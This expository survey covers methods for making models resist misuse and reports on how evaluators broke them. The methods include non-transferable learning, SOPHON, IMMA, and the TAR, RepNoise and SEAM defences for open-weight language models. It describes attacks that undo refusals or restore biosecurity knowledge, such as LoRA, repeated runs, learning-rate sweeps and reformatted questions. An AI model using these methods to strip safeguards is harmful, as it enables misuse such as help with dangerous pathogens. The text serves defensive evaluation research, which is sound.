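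An attacker can learn a lot from a classifier's labels alone. Companies that sell access to an image classifier often return a probability for every class, and a student can learn from all of them. Ullah and Khojasteh adapted antidistillation sampling to distort these probabilities without changing the top class, so customers who use only the label are unaffected. A student trained on the distorted probabilities scored 17.4 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 than a student with full access to the undefended classifier. But a student trained on the labels alone scored 17.1 and 29.7 points higher than the one trained on distorted probabilities, which is within half a point of the student with full access.

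## Can a model be trained to fail in one domain and stay that way?

A developer can train a model to work normally on one kind of data and do little better than guessing on another. Making that failure last is much harder. In a 2025 benchmark of five such methods for image classifiers, every method had at least one attack that restored most of the lost accuracy. All of these methods change the weights the developer publishes, so they don't need the image owners' help.

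### Training a model to fail

A domain here means a type of input, such as handwritten digits or photographs of house numbers. In *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues proposed training a classifier to do well in a permitted domain and badly in a restricted one. They mainly wanted to protect companies' investment in models by limiting which data customers could use them on. They also give the example of a recommendation system trained on adults' data that its owner doesn't want used on teenagers.

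Their method minimises

$$L_S-\min\big(\beta,\ \alpha\,L_A\,L_{dis}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad L_{dis}=\min\big(\beta',\ \alpha'\,\text{MMD}\big)$$

L_S is the loss in the permitted domain and L_A the loss in the restricted one. The α's scale the terms. The β's cap them, because a loss can grow without limit and would otherwise take over the training. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how differently the network represents the two domains internally:

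$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\|z_S-z_S'\|^2}-2\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\|z_S-z_A\|^2}+\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\|z_A-z_A'\|^2}$$

Here z_S and z_S' are the network's features for two random permitted pictures, and z_A and z_A' are its features for two random restricted ones. Each exponential is 1 when the two sets of features it compares are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. The MMD is therefore 0 if the two domains' features follow the same distribution, and it approaches 2 if each domain forms a tight cluster far from the other.

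Without the MMD, training could raise L_A by changing only the last part of the network, which turns features into labels. The features would still be useful, and an attacker could retrain the last part with a few labelled pictures. Multiplying L_A by the MMD term, L_dis, prevents this. Suppose L_S is 0.1, L_A is 5 and α is 0.1, the value used in the paper. If the features of the two domains coincide, L_dis is 0 and the total is 0.1, however badly the network does in the restricted domain. If the features are far enough apart for L_dis to reach 0.2, the total falls to 0.1 − 0.1 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.

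In one test, the permitted domain was MNIST-M, handwritten digits on varied backgrounds, and the restricted domain was MNIST, similar digits on a plain background. A network trained normally on MNIST-M correctly classified 91.3% of MNIST-M digits and 97.0% of MNIST digits. After non-transferable learning, its accuracy was 89.2% on MNIST-M and 11.7% on MNIST, where guessing gets about 10%.

A developer without restricted data can use a generator to make pictures that differ from the permitted ones to various degrees and treat those as restricted, but this is less reliable than using real restricted data. For a network trained on synthetic digits, accuracy on MNIST fell from 60.4% to 39.2% with the generated pictures, whereas it fell to 10.7% when the developer could train on MNIST itself.

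### Why failing isn't resisting

The formula above scores the network as published, before any later training. A network can fail completely and still need only a few training steps to succeed, just as the hen-and-duck classifier needed only a new cut-off. In the notation of the company's problem, non-transferable learning raises the restricted loss at θ, while tamper resistance has to raise it at attack(θ), the weights after someone has fine-tuned them.

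Wang, Xu and colleagues tried six existing methods for removing ownership marks from a network. Accuracy on the restricted domain stayed below 17%, but these attackers used permitted pictures. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested fine-tuning on the restricted domain itself, using a network pretrained on ten easy ImageNet classes, with CIFAR-10 as the restricted domain. Non-transferable learning delayed the attacker only briefly. The treated network started at 10.3% accuracy and reached 72.5% after five passes through the data and 84.4% after twenty, compared with 84.8% for an untreated network.

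The attacker may not even need restricted data. In *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, Hong, Shen and Liu (2024) noticed that these networks also fail on slightly altered permitted pictures. With moderate random noise added to MNIST, a normal network still read 95.6% of the digits. A network treated with the original method read 66.1%, and one treated with CUTI-domain, a later variant, read 9.1%. The networks seem to fail the same way as in the restricted domain, confidently giving nearly every picture the same label. Repairing the failure on altered permitted pictures therefore repairs much of it in the restricted domain too.

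The TransNTL attack, which came three years after the original paper, used a tenth of the permitted domain's training data. With CIFAR-10 as the permitted domain and STL-10, a similar set of photographs, as the restricted one, the attack raised accuracy on STL-10 from 10.1% to 49.7% for the original method and from 9.9% to 62.3% for CUTI-domain. An unprotected network scored 68.5%.

Hong, Shen and Liu also suggest a fix: training the network in advance to treat altered permitted pictures like unaltered ones. With this fix, CUTI-domain's accuracy on STL-10 stayed at 10.0% under the same attack. On a harder pair of datasets, its accuracy rose from 7.0% to 23.6%, where an unprotected network only reaches 34.0%. They tested the fix against the attack it was made for, so a different attack could still succeed.

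### NTLBench

*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) compared five methods under the same conditions in a benchmark called NTLBench. It ran 15 attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and each attack used a tenth of the training data. Without any fine-tuning on the restricted domain, unprotected networks scored 88.2% in the permitted domain and 65.7% in the restricted one. The last three columns give the highest restricted accuracy that any attack reached with each kind of data.

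| Method | Permitted, before attack | Restricted, before attack | Permitted data | Labelled restricted data | Unlabelled restricted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 83.9% | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1% | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 87.2% | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0% | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |
| SOPHON | 69.5% | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |

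Every figure in the "permitted data" column comes from TransNTL. Ordinary fine-tuning on permitted pictures did little against the first four methods, with restricted accuracy reaching at most 16.2%. So a user who fine-tunes such a model for its intended purpose probably won't remove the protection by accident.

CUTI-domain's 15.9% under fine-tuning with labelled restricted data overstates its resistance, because an attacker who has labels can ignore them, and attackers without labels reached 63.8%. The 15.9% run also cut permitted accuracy from 85.1% to 13.3%, so the fine-tuning had wrecked the network. The original method's 37.8% overstates its resistance too, since Deng and colleagues recovered nearly everything on a different network. Low numbers in that column may only mean that nobody searched hard for a fine-tuning run that worked.

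The methods also harmed the permitted use more on varied pictures than on digits. On DomainNet, one of the benchmark's more complex datasets, an unprotected network classified 45.6% of permitted pictures correctly. The original method lowered that to 7.6%.

### SOPHON

SOPHON has a more ambitious goal than the other four methods. Deng and colleagues want fine-tuning the protected model to cost at least as much as training a new one from scratch, which is also the standard that Henderson and colleagues set for task blocking. To get there, the developer simulates the fine-tuning in advance:

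1. Copy the current weights and choose a simulated attacker, who has a particular step size and batch size and either keeps or resets the network's last layer.
2. Fine-tune the copy on restricted data for 50 steps.
3. After each step, measure the copy's loss on other restricted pictures.
4. Add up the results and adjust the original weights, not the copy's, so that simulated attackers do worse.
5. Train the original weights on permitted data to repair any damage, then start again with a new copy.

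The default is 800 rounds. The quantity in step 4 is

$$L_{FTS}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{i,k}\,L_\alpha\big(f^k\mid\phi_i,T_i\big)$$

where φ_i is the i-th simulated attacker, f^k is the copy after k steps, T_i is the set of pictures for measuring the loss, and γ sets how much each step counts. Including every step makes sense because a real attacker can stop whenever the model is good enough.

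Doing step 4 exactly would take a lot of computation, because the developer would have to work out how a small change to the starting weights alters all 50 later steps. SOPHON instead computes gradients at the copy's weights and applies them to the starting weights. This takes less computation but, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, may be less accurate.

The choice of loss also affects how stable training is and which tasks are blocked. Maximising the usual classification loss can make training break down, because its gradient grows as the model gets worse. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 1%, the gradient with respect to that label's score has a size of 0.99, so updates remain large even when the model is already failing. SOPHON can instead minimise −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. The gradient then has a size of p, or 0.01 in this case,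 so the updates shrink as the model fails. Another version trains the model to give all labels equal probability. It needs no labelled data, but it blocks every task on those pictures. The −log(1 − p) version is more selective and could, for example, block the classification of faces by race while leaving other uses of the same photographs open.

On CIFAR-10, the protected network reached at most 15.2% accuracy after 5,000 fine-tuning steps, while a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%. Accuracy in the permitted domain was 96.2%, down from 99.6%. The results were similar for four other restricted datasets. Deng and colleagues also protected a small image generator against learning to draw faces. Its error on faces fell from 0.990 to 0.705 in twenty passes and was still falling when the test ended. A generator trained from scratch reached 0.479.

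The protection held up less well in longer runs. Those 5,000 steps used a simple optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. With optimisers that adapt their step sizes, accuracy was still rising at the end, so Deng and colleagues continued for another thirty passes. Accuracy then reached 75.6% and 78.8% with two of the three optimisers, both more than ten points above training from scratch. With the third, it averaged 49.8% but varied very widely between runs, which suggests that some runs overcame the protection and others did not.

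One of the two successful optimisers was the one that SOPHON simulates, but the developer simulated only 50 steps and the real run took about 12,500. Deng and colleagues point out that this is about ten times the effort of training from scratch. Still, fifty passes over a collection of tiny pictures takes little compute, and the attacker ends up with a better model.

SOPHON did less well in an independent test, NTLBench. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the restricted data raised its accuracy in the restricted domain from 24.8% to 72.9%, the highest of the five methods, although only SOPHON was designed with this attack in mind. It also had the lowest accuracy in the permitted domain before any attack. The task was harder in one respect, because the two domains, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, contain much the same classes, whereas those in the SOPHON paper had different classes. It is difficult to make a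 network worse at recognising trucks in one set of photographs without also making it worse at recognising them in the other.

SOPHON's stated aim is to trap the model in a local optimum, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse although better weights exist further away. Relying on such a trap may be a deeper reason why SOPHON fails. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, argue that bad local optima are rare in deep networks and hard to compute even where they exist. Training with enough randomness can also escape them. The long runs are consistent with this argument, but they don't prove that a local optimum held the network at first. Condition-number immunisation instead tries to slow the attacker's training.

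### IMMA

IMMA applies the idea to text-to-image generators. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, write the developer's problem as

$$\max_{\theta\in S}\ L_A(x_I,c;\theta,\phi^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}L_A(x_A,c;\theta,\phi)$$

Here c is the concept to block, such as an artist's style, and x_A and x_I are separate samples of pictures that show it. φ is what the copier trains, which may be a few of the generator's layers or just a new word. In the second line, the simulated copier learns the concept as well as possible. In the first, the developer changes the generator's weights θ so that the copier still does badly. S limits these changes to the layers that connect the caption to the picture.

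SOPHON simulates fifty fine-tuning steps, starting from a fresh copy of the model each round. IMMA simulates only one step per round, but its simulated attacker continues from where the previous round left off, so it gradually becomes well trained. Carrying over this progress turned out to be necessary, because when Zheng and Yeh restarted the attacker in every round, the final generator could still learn the concept.

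The IMMA paper's main argument for protecting the model is that a developer could treat the generator once, while Glaze and Mist require every artist to treat every picture before publishing it. IMMA would also cover pictures that are already online. Cleaning the pictures, which defeats Glaze and Mist, doesn't remove IMMA's protection because that protection is in the model. In a comparison using Textual Inversion, both Mist and IMMA stopped the generator from learning a particular object. After JPEG compression of the pictures, Mist failed and IMMA still worked, provided that its training had included compressed pictures. The evidence for this consists of example images.

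The main test used generators from which an earlier method had already erased a concept. Without IMMA, three passes of fine-tuning on 20 pictures raised a classifier's recognition of the erased object from 1.3% to 45.5% of the generator's attempts. With IMMA, the classifier recognised it in only 2.2%. But IMMA also made the generator worse at nine objects it was not meant to block, with recognition falling from 70.6% to 49.3%. When garbage trucks were the blocked object, recognition of the others fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation.

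The results for artists' styles are less clear. IMMA made copies less similar to the originals by 15% to 40% on one automatic measure, but by only 1% to 9% on another. All 30 people in a small study judged the unprotected generator's copies to be closer and better. Protection was weakest against DreamBooth, where IMMA lowered similarity by an average of 12% on the more sensitive measure, compared with 37% for Textual Inversion. For two of ten objects, the protected generator made the closer copies. Rosati and colleagues count IMMA among the methods that fail under systematic evaluation.

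Even if IMMA worked perfectly, the illustrator would have to rely on the model's developer to apply it before releasing the weights, whereas she can run Glaze herself. The protection would also cover only that one generator. Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose unprotected weights are already public, so a copier can use those instead.

Each treatment also blocks a single concept, although the paper has some preliminary results with several. To protect thousands of artists, a developer would need sample pictures from each of them, and the damage to other concepts might add up. Protecting faces is especially awkward because people would have to hand over photographs of themselves to keep a generator from learning what they look like.

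### Restricting all fine-tuning

SOPHON and IMMA both require the developer to specify in advance what to block and to have examples of it. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by making a language model harder to fine-tune for any task. Like the lock of Sakamoto and colleagues, this method is not selective, so it hinders legitimate users such as hospitals as much as attackers.

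Private Mask Pre-Training starts with a short warm-up that identifies the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. Pretraining then updates only those weights and leaves the other 30% at their random starting values. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps secret the mask, which is the list of weights it trained. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both groups. This disturbs what the model has learned, because the trained weights have adapted to the others staying fixed. Someone with the mask can update only the trained weights and get better results.

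Wang, Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Fine-tuning raised the larger model's average over the nine reported scores from 38.4% to 68.6% in the normal version and from 42.2% to 59.6% in the masked version, so an unauthorised user still gets more than half the usual gain. On film reviews, the masked model reached 76.0%, against 83.1% for the normal one. Longer training and other step sizes didn't close the gap.

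It is unclear how much of this gap comes from resistance. The paper argues that the mask does not reduce the published model's capability, because both versions score about the same before fine-tuning. But at that stage both versions score close to chance on most of these tasks, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a loss. The larger model was pretrained on only about 164 million tokens, which is very little for its size. A model with 70% of its weights trained may just have learned less, which would also make it worse after fine-tuning. Two results count against this being the whole explanation. Fine-tuning worked better with the mask than without it, and a random mask of the same size gave weaker protection than the one from the warm-up.

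The protection also depends on the mask staying secret. The paper argues that an attacker can't find the mask by looking at gradients, but it assumes the attacker doesn't know the mask's size or what its gradients typically look like. It doesn't test an attacker who has studied the method. Sharing the mask with trusted users restores some legitimate use, but doesn't limit what they can train the model to do. The hospital's copy would work equally well for training the model on dangerous pathogens, and if someone leaked it, the developer couldn't change the mask for weights already published.

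## Can a released language model resist harmful fine-tuning?

Several research teams have built language models that withstood the teams' own attempts at harmful fine-tuning. When outside researchers repeated or varied those attempts, they usually brought the harmful behaviour back within a few hundred training steps. Some defences slow an attacker down, but the attack takes only a few times longer. TAR, one of the strongest defences, also makes the model much worse at ordinary tasks.

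### Refusing and not knowing

A company that wants to keep its language model from helping with dangerous pathogens can train it to refuse such requests, which leaves the knowledge in the weights. It can also try to remove the knowledge, so that the model couldn't give useful answers even if it complied. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes a similar distinction between alignment safeguards and limits on capability, and notes that fine-tuning can undo both, sometimes even when the training data looks harmless.

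An attacker can undo a model's refusals just by training it to comply again. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" to a model's abilities, and that removing the wrapper restores the original behaviour. If the knowledge itself has been removed, the attacker needs training data that contains it. Removing knowledge should therefore be the stronger protection, if a developer can do it.

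To measure a model's dangerous knowledge, most researchers use WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that someone with dangerous information would probably have, rather than asking for that information directly. Random guessing gets 25% of them right. To measure refusals, researchers send the model harmful requests and use an automatic judge to score the answers.

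### TAR: training against simulated attacks

The idea of building this resistance into a language model comes from Henderson and colleagues' work on self-destructing models. They noted that people had already fine-tuned a language model on hate speech and let it post on the forum 4chan, and had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to make abusive images. Access controls had failed to prevent this, so they wanted developers to make the weights themselves as harmless as possible. Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring, adapts meta-learning, which normally looks for starting weights that help a model learn new tasks quickly, to find weights from which it learns one particular task badly.

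TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), published by Tamirisa and colleagues in August 2024, applies this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to survive fine-tuning. For dangerous knowledge, this safeguard pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards random vectors. The developer then trains the model for 750 rounds against simulated 64-step attacks, using much the same procedure as SOPHON.

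Much depends on L_TR, the developer's score for the attacked model. When Tamirisa and colleagues used the attacker's loss with a minus sign, as Henderson and colleagues had, the model learned to make that loss shoot up in the first few steps, and the attacker quickly recovered. They therefore switched to a score that rewards uncertainty:

$$L_{TR}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)\Big]$$

Here p(v) is the probability that the attacked model gives to v as the next token of a dangerous text. The score is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all tokens. If there were four possible tokens, a model that gave each 25% would score −1.39, while one that gave 97% to a single token and 1% to each of the others would score −0.17. The developer prefers the first model because it would pick tokens at random. With this score, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated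 attacks.

The table shows results on knowledge removal reported by TAR's inventors. The post-attack figures are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. LLMU, an ordinary method for removing knowledge, performed best among the alternatives to TAR.

| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| LLMU, before attack | 29.9% | 30.1% | 27.6% |
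| LLMU, after attack | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Other subjects, undefended | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other subjects, with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

Judged by these averages alone, TAR would be a large advance, though it lowered scores on other subjects by about 11 percentage points. Its results for refusals were much weaker, even in the original paper's tests. For refusals, L_TR rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

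### RepNoise: turning harmful representations into noise

TAR has to simulate attacks, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove what an attacker would build on instead. A representation is the set of numbers that a layer of the network passes to the next layer as it reads a text. RepNoise trains the model to minimise

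$$L=\ell_{stability}+\alpha\,\ell_{noise}-\beta\,\ell_{ascent}$$

The first term is the usual loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The middle term measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. The developer computes it layer by layer with the MMD, the same measure of difference that non-transferable learning uses. The last term is the loss on harmful answers, which training raises because of the minus sign. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

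As in non-transferable learning, raising the loss isn't enough, because it mainly changes the last few layers, and an attacker can repair those. The argument for adding noise uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let X be a harmful question, Z the representation it produces partway through the network, and Y the answer. Since the answer depends on the question only through Z,

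$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z)$$

Suppose four questions are equally common. If each produces its own representation, Z carries two bits of information, enough to tell all four apart. If each pair of questions shares a representation, Z carries one bit, and the later layers can at best narrow the question down to a pair. If every question produces the same random noise, Z carries no information, and the later layers can do no better than guessing.

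Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model. They fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, and a classifier scored the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). With RepNoise, the score reached at most 0.13. When they removed the noise term from RepNoise, it reached at least 0.70, so the protection depended on that term. The protection also disappeared when they froze the first ten layers while applying RepNoise, which fits their view that the defence has to work across the model's layers.

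The defence changed the model's scores on seven standard tests by no more than about two percentage points, and fine-tuning the model for five harmless writing tasks worked as well as before. In another test, the researchers left out five kinds of harm, such as violent crime, when applying the defence, then attacked the model with examples of them. Harmfulness stayed at 0.14 or below.

RepNoise seemed to meet all four of the conditions that Rosati and colleagues had set for immunisation, though it met the generalisation condition only within a single dataset. Fine-tuning on a different collection of harmful questions could break it, and a defence built on harmful questions didn't protect against fine-tuning on toxic text. They also found that higher learning rates with more data could defeat it. The failure on new data is serious because a company has to guess what data an attacker will use.

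### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

SEAM, introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), doesn't try to stop the attacker's training. It tries to make that training ruin the rest of the model, so that the attacker ends up with a willing assistant that is no longer good at anything. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give its objective in a form equivalent to

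$$L=-\log \ell_{harm}+\cos(g_{harm},\,g_{benign})+\lambda\,\ell_{refuse}$$

The loss on harmful answers is ℓ_harm, and the loss on safe refusals of the same requests is ℓ_refuse. The gradient of the loss is g_harm on harmful text and g_benign on harmless text. Minimising the cosine similarity of these two gradients pushes them towards opposite directions.

The effect follows from the approximation used to explain unlearnable pictures. A training step of size η on harmful text changes the loss on harmless text by about −η(g_harm · g_benign), where g_harm and g_benign are the gradients of the loss on harmful and harmless text. Suppose these gradients have lengths 2 and 3, and η is 0.01. If the cosine between them is 0.5 in an ordinary model, their dot product is 3, and one step on harmful text lowers the loss on harmless text by about 0.03. If SEAM brings the cosine to −0.5, the same step raises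 that loss by about 0.03.

The first term moves the model away from harmful answers before release. The logarithm limits this effect by weakening it as the loss grows. The formula doesn't include the loss on harmless text itself. Training on refusals was found to do more to keep the model stable.

One weakness of SEAM is that its cosine measures the gradients only at the published weights. The gradients change as the attacker's training moves the weights, and the formula doesn't guarantee that they will still be opposed after fifty steps. TAR at least simulates a 64-step attack. It is unclear whether this weakness matters in practice, because the two main outside tests of such defences, by Qi and colleagues and by Hossain and colleagues, didn't include SEAM.

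### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the first of those tests, on RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the protected weights that the methods' developers had published, and released their results in December 2024, seven months after RepNoise appeared and four months after TAR.

They first tested RepNoise with its inventors' own attack and code, except that they shuffled the training examples and ran the attack five times. The original code used a fixed order, so it gave the same result every time. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

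TAR failed in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each attack scored above 60%, not far below the model's score before TAR. The published figures lay within the range of the new ones, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported their runs correctly but had done too few of them.

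This matters because an attacker can do several runs and keep the best one. If a single run works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A defence that stops most runs therefore only makes the attacker do a few times as many.

Averaging results across attacks hides the same problem. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same approach on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a very common kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power because it trains a small set of added weights, and LoRA largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks leave a model with a score of 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is still below 28%, but an attacker will use LoRA. The current version of the paper, which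 acknowledges discussions with Qi and several of Qi's co-authors, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

Qi and colleagues also looked into why TAR stopped some runs. They found enormous gradients at the start of those runs and suspect that the first few updates damaged the weights too badly for the model to recover. A small change to the training settings avoided most of this, and the attack then succeeded reliably. This resembles the flaw Tamirisa and colleagues had found in the older score, where the attacker's loss shot up early and soon came down again. Their new score removed that flaw from the 64-step attacks they simulated, but something similar seems to have remained in the real ones.

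RepNoise and TAR still made some attacks less reliable, and Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may make attacks more difficult. They mostly object to how broad the claims are. They compare the problem to rating burglar-resistant safes, which can be certified to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which attacks a model resists and for how long, although the delay also gives a safe's owner a chance to call the police.

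### Had the knowledge gone?

Both defences are said to remove knowledge from the model. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on unrelated material, which shouldn't bring back knowledge that is gone. After they fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, it largely went back to answering harmful questions. They fine-tuned the TAR model on the data that TAR is designed to preserve, which is unrelated to biological weapons, and its biosecurity score largely recovered.

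The return of the behaviour after 100 harmless examples suggests that most of what the model needed was still there. One test in the RepNoise paper is evidence against this. A simple linear classifier, trained to tell from the model's representations whether a text was harmful, did significantly worse after RepNoise, and fine-tuning the model on harmful data didn't restore the classifier's accuracy. But the return of the behaviour is more direct evidence. The classifier test shows that one kind of information had become harder for a linear classifier to read, and telling that a question is harmful isn't the same as knowing the answer.

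Biosecurity knowledge could be drawn out of the first version of the TAR model without fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues put the biosecurity questions in a different format and read the full answers, the model got more than 45% right, compared with about 25% in the standard test. It had partly stopped answering in the expected way. A second version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. More generally, if a safeguard leaves the knowledge in place, an attacker can bypass it without training the model, as Kuo and colleagues found with both TAR and SEAM.

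Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that no treatment after pretraining can remove knowledge thoroughly. This is one reason for the interest in filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data instead.

### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues studied two defences closely. TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues presented in August 2026, covers many more models, but it tests whether models refuse requests, not whether they lack the knowledge to answer them.

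The main experiment covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different defence, using weights published by the defence's inventors. The researchers ran nine attacks on each model. Six fine-tuned it on harmful material, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, as an ordinary customer might, and one altered its internal activity while it was running. The software tested 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 trials.

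A judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers took the most harmful result in which the model kept at least 90% of its earlier score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes attacks that damage the model so badly that it would be of little help to anyone planning harm. One such attack made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model look very harmful but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

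All 21 models failed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The most successful attack on each raised its harmfulness above 0.74, and to between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The strongest attack was the most successful on 14 of the models and averaged 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised harmfulness, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals.

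Only two of the five defended models showed any improvement. CRL, which trains the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference against malicious attacks. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to 0.76, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

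TAR's improvement is hard to interpret because the model also lost more than half of its general score. The judge gives higher marks for specific and convincing answers, and a weaker model will probably write worse answers to harmful questions too. Part of the 0.12 improvement may therefore come from the loss of general ability rather than from resistance to fine-tuning.

Larger models were no harder to attack. The researchers fine-tuned two of them with LoRA on only 64 harmful examples, using 30 trials each. Harmfulness reached 0.86 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 for a Llama model with 70 billion. With the same kind of attack, it had reached 0.81 and 0.83 for the Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

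### Where tuned defences helped

The inventors' published weights may not have shown these defences at their best, so Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. With the default settings, four of the seven were within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

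Several of these methods were meant for milder conditions, such as a company's fine-tuning service, where a customer's data contains a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. The researchers simulated this with a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, using data that was only 2% harmful. They then searched for the best settings for two defences, much as they had for the attacks, and ran new attacks on the resulting models.

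Tuning the defences helped against the weaker attack. Booster, which trains a model so that a harmful training step helps the attacker less, reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A variant of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also reduced the model's general ability less than the default one did. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the loss fell from 14 points to 8.

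None of this carried over to the full-strength attack, where every version of both defences ended at 0.82 or higher. The tuning also favoured the defender, who knew the attack in advance. So these methods may be worth using against accidents and half-hearted misuse, which are real concerns for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. They probably won't stop an attacker who has open weights and a dataset made entirely of harmful examples.

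### How the learning rate changes the answer

TamperBench doesn't test whether fine-tuning can restore hazardous knowledge, which TAR was mainly meant to prevent, but a 2026 experiment by Rosati and colleagues does. It appears in the same paper that criticises SOPHON's reliance on local optima and proves a limit on defences that slow training down. They tried to restore biosecurity knowledge to protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, repeated each attack at five learning rates, and recorded how many steps the model needed to score above 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The table gives the learning rates as multiples of the lowest.

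| | Score at the start | Lowest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

TAR's resistance depended on the learning rate, so testing only the lowest rate would have been misleading. At that rate, 510 steps of training had almost no effect. At ten times that rate, the same model passed 60% after about 66 steps and finished at 63.8%, well above the undefended model's starting score of 48.2% in this test.

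In the table, TAR multiplied the number of steps needed for relearning by between three and seven at the four higher learning rates, compared with the undefended model. RepNoise multiplied it by about 1.5 or less, except at the highest rate. These increases are real, but the undefended model needed very few steps. An attacker who didn't know the right learning rate could run all five attacks on the TAR model in about 844 steps in total. Rosati and colleagues compared ten earlier defences in this way, and none withstood ordinary fine-tuning once they varied the learning rate.

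RepNoise wasn't designed for these biosecurity questions, so its row is a weaker test of its inventors' claims than TAR's. Still, the large effect of a single setting helps explain why careful teams got such different results. An evaluation that covers too few learning rates can make a weak defence look durable, and a low rate is especially misleading because the training appears to run normally.

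### Claimed and tested durability

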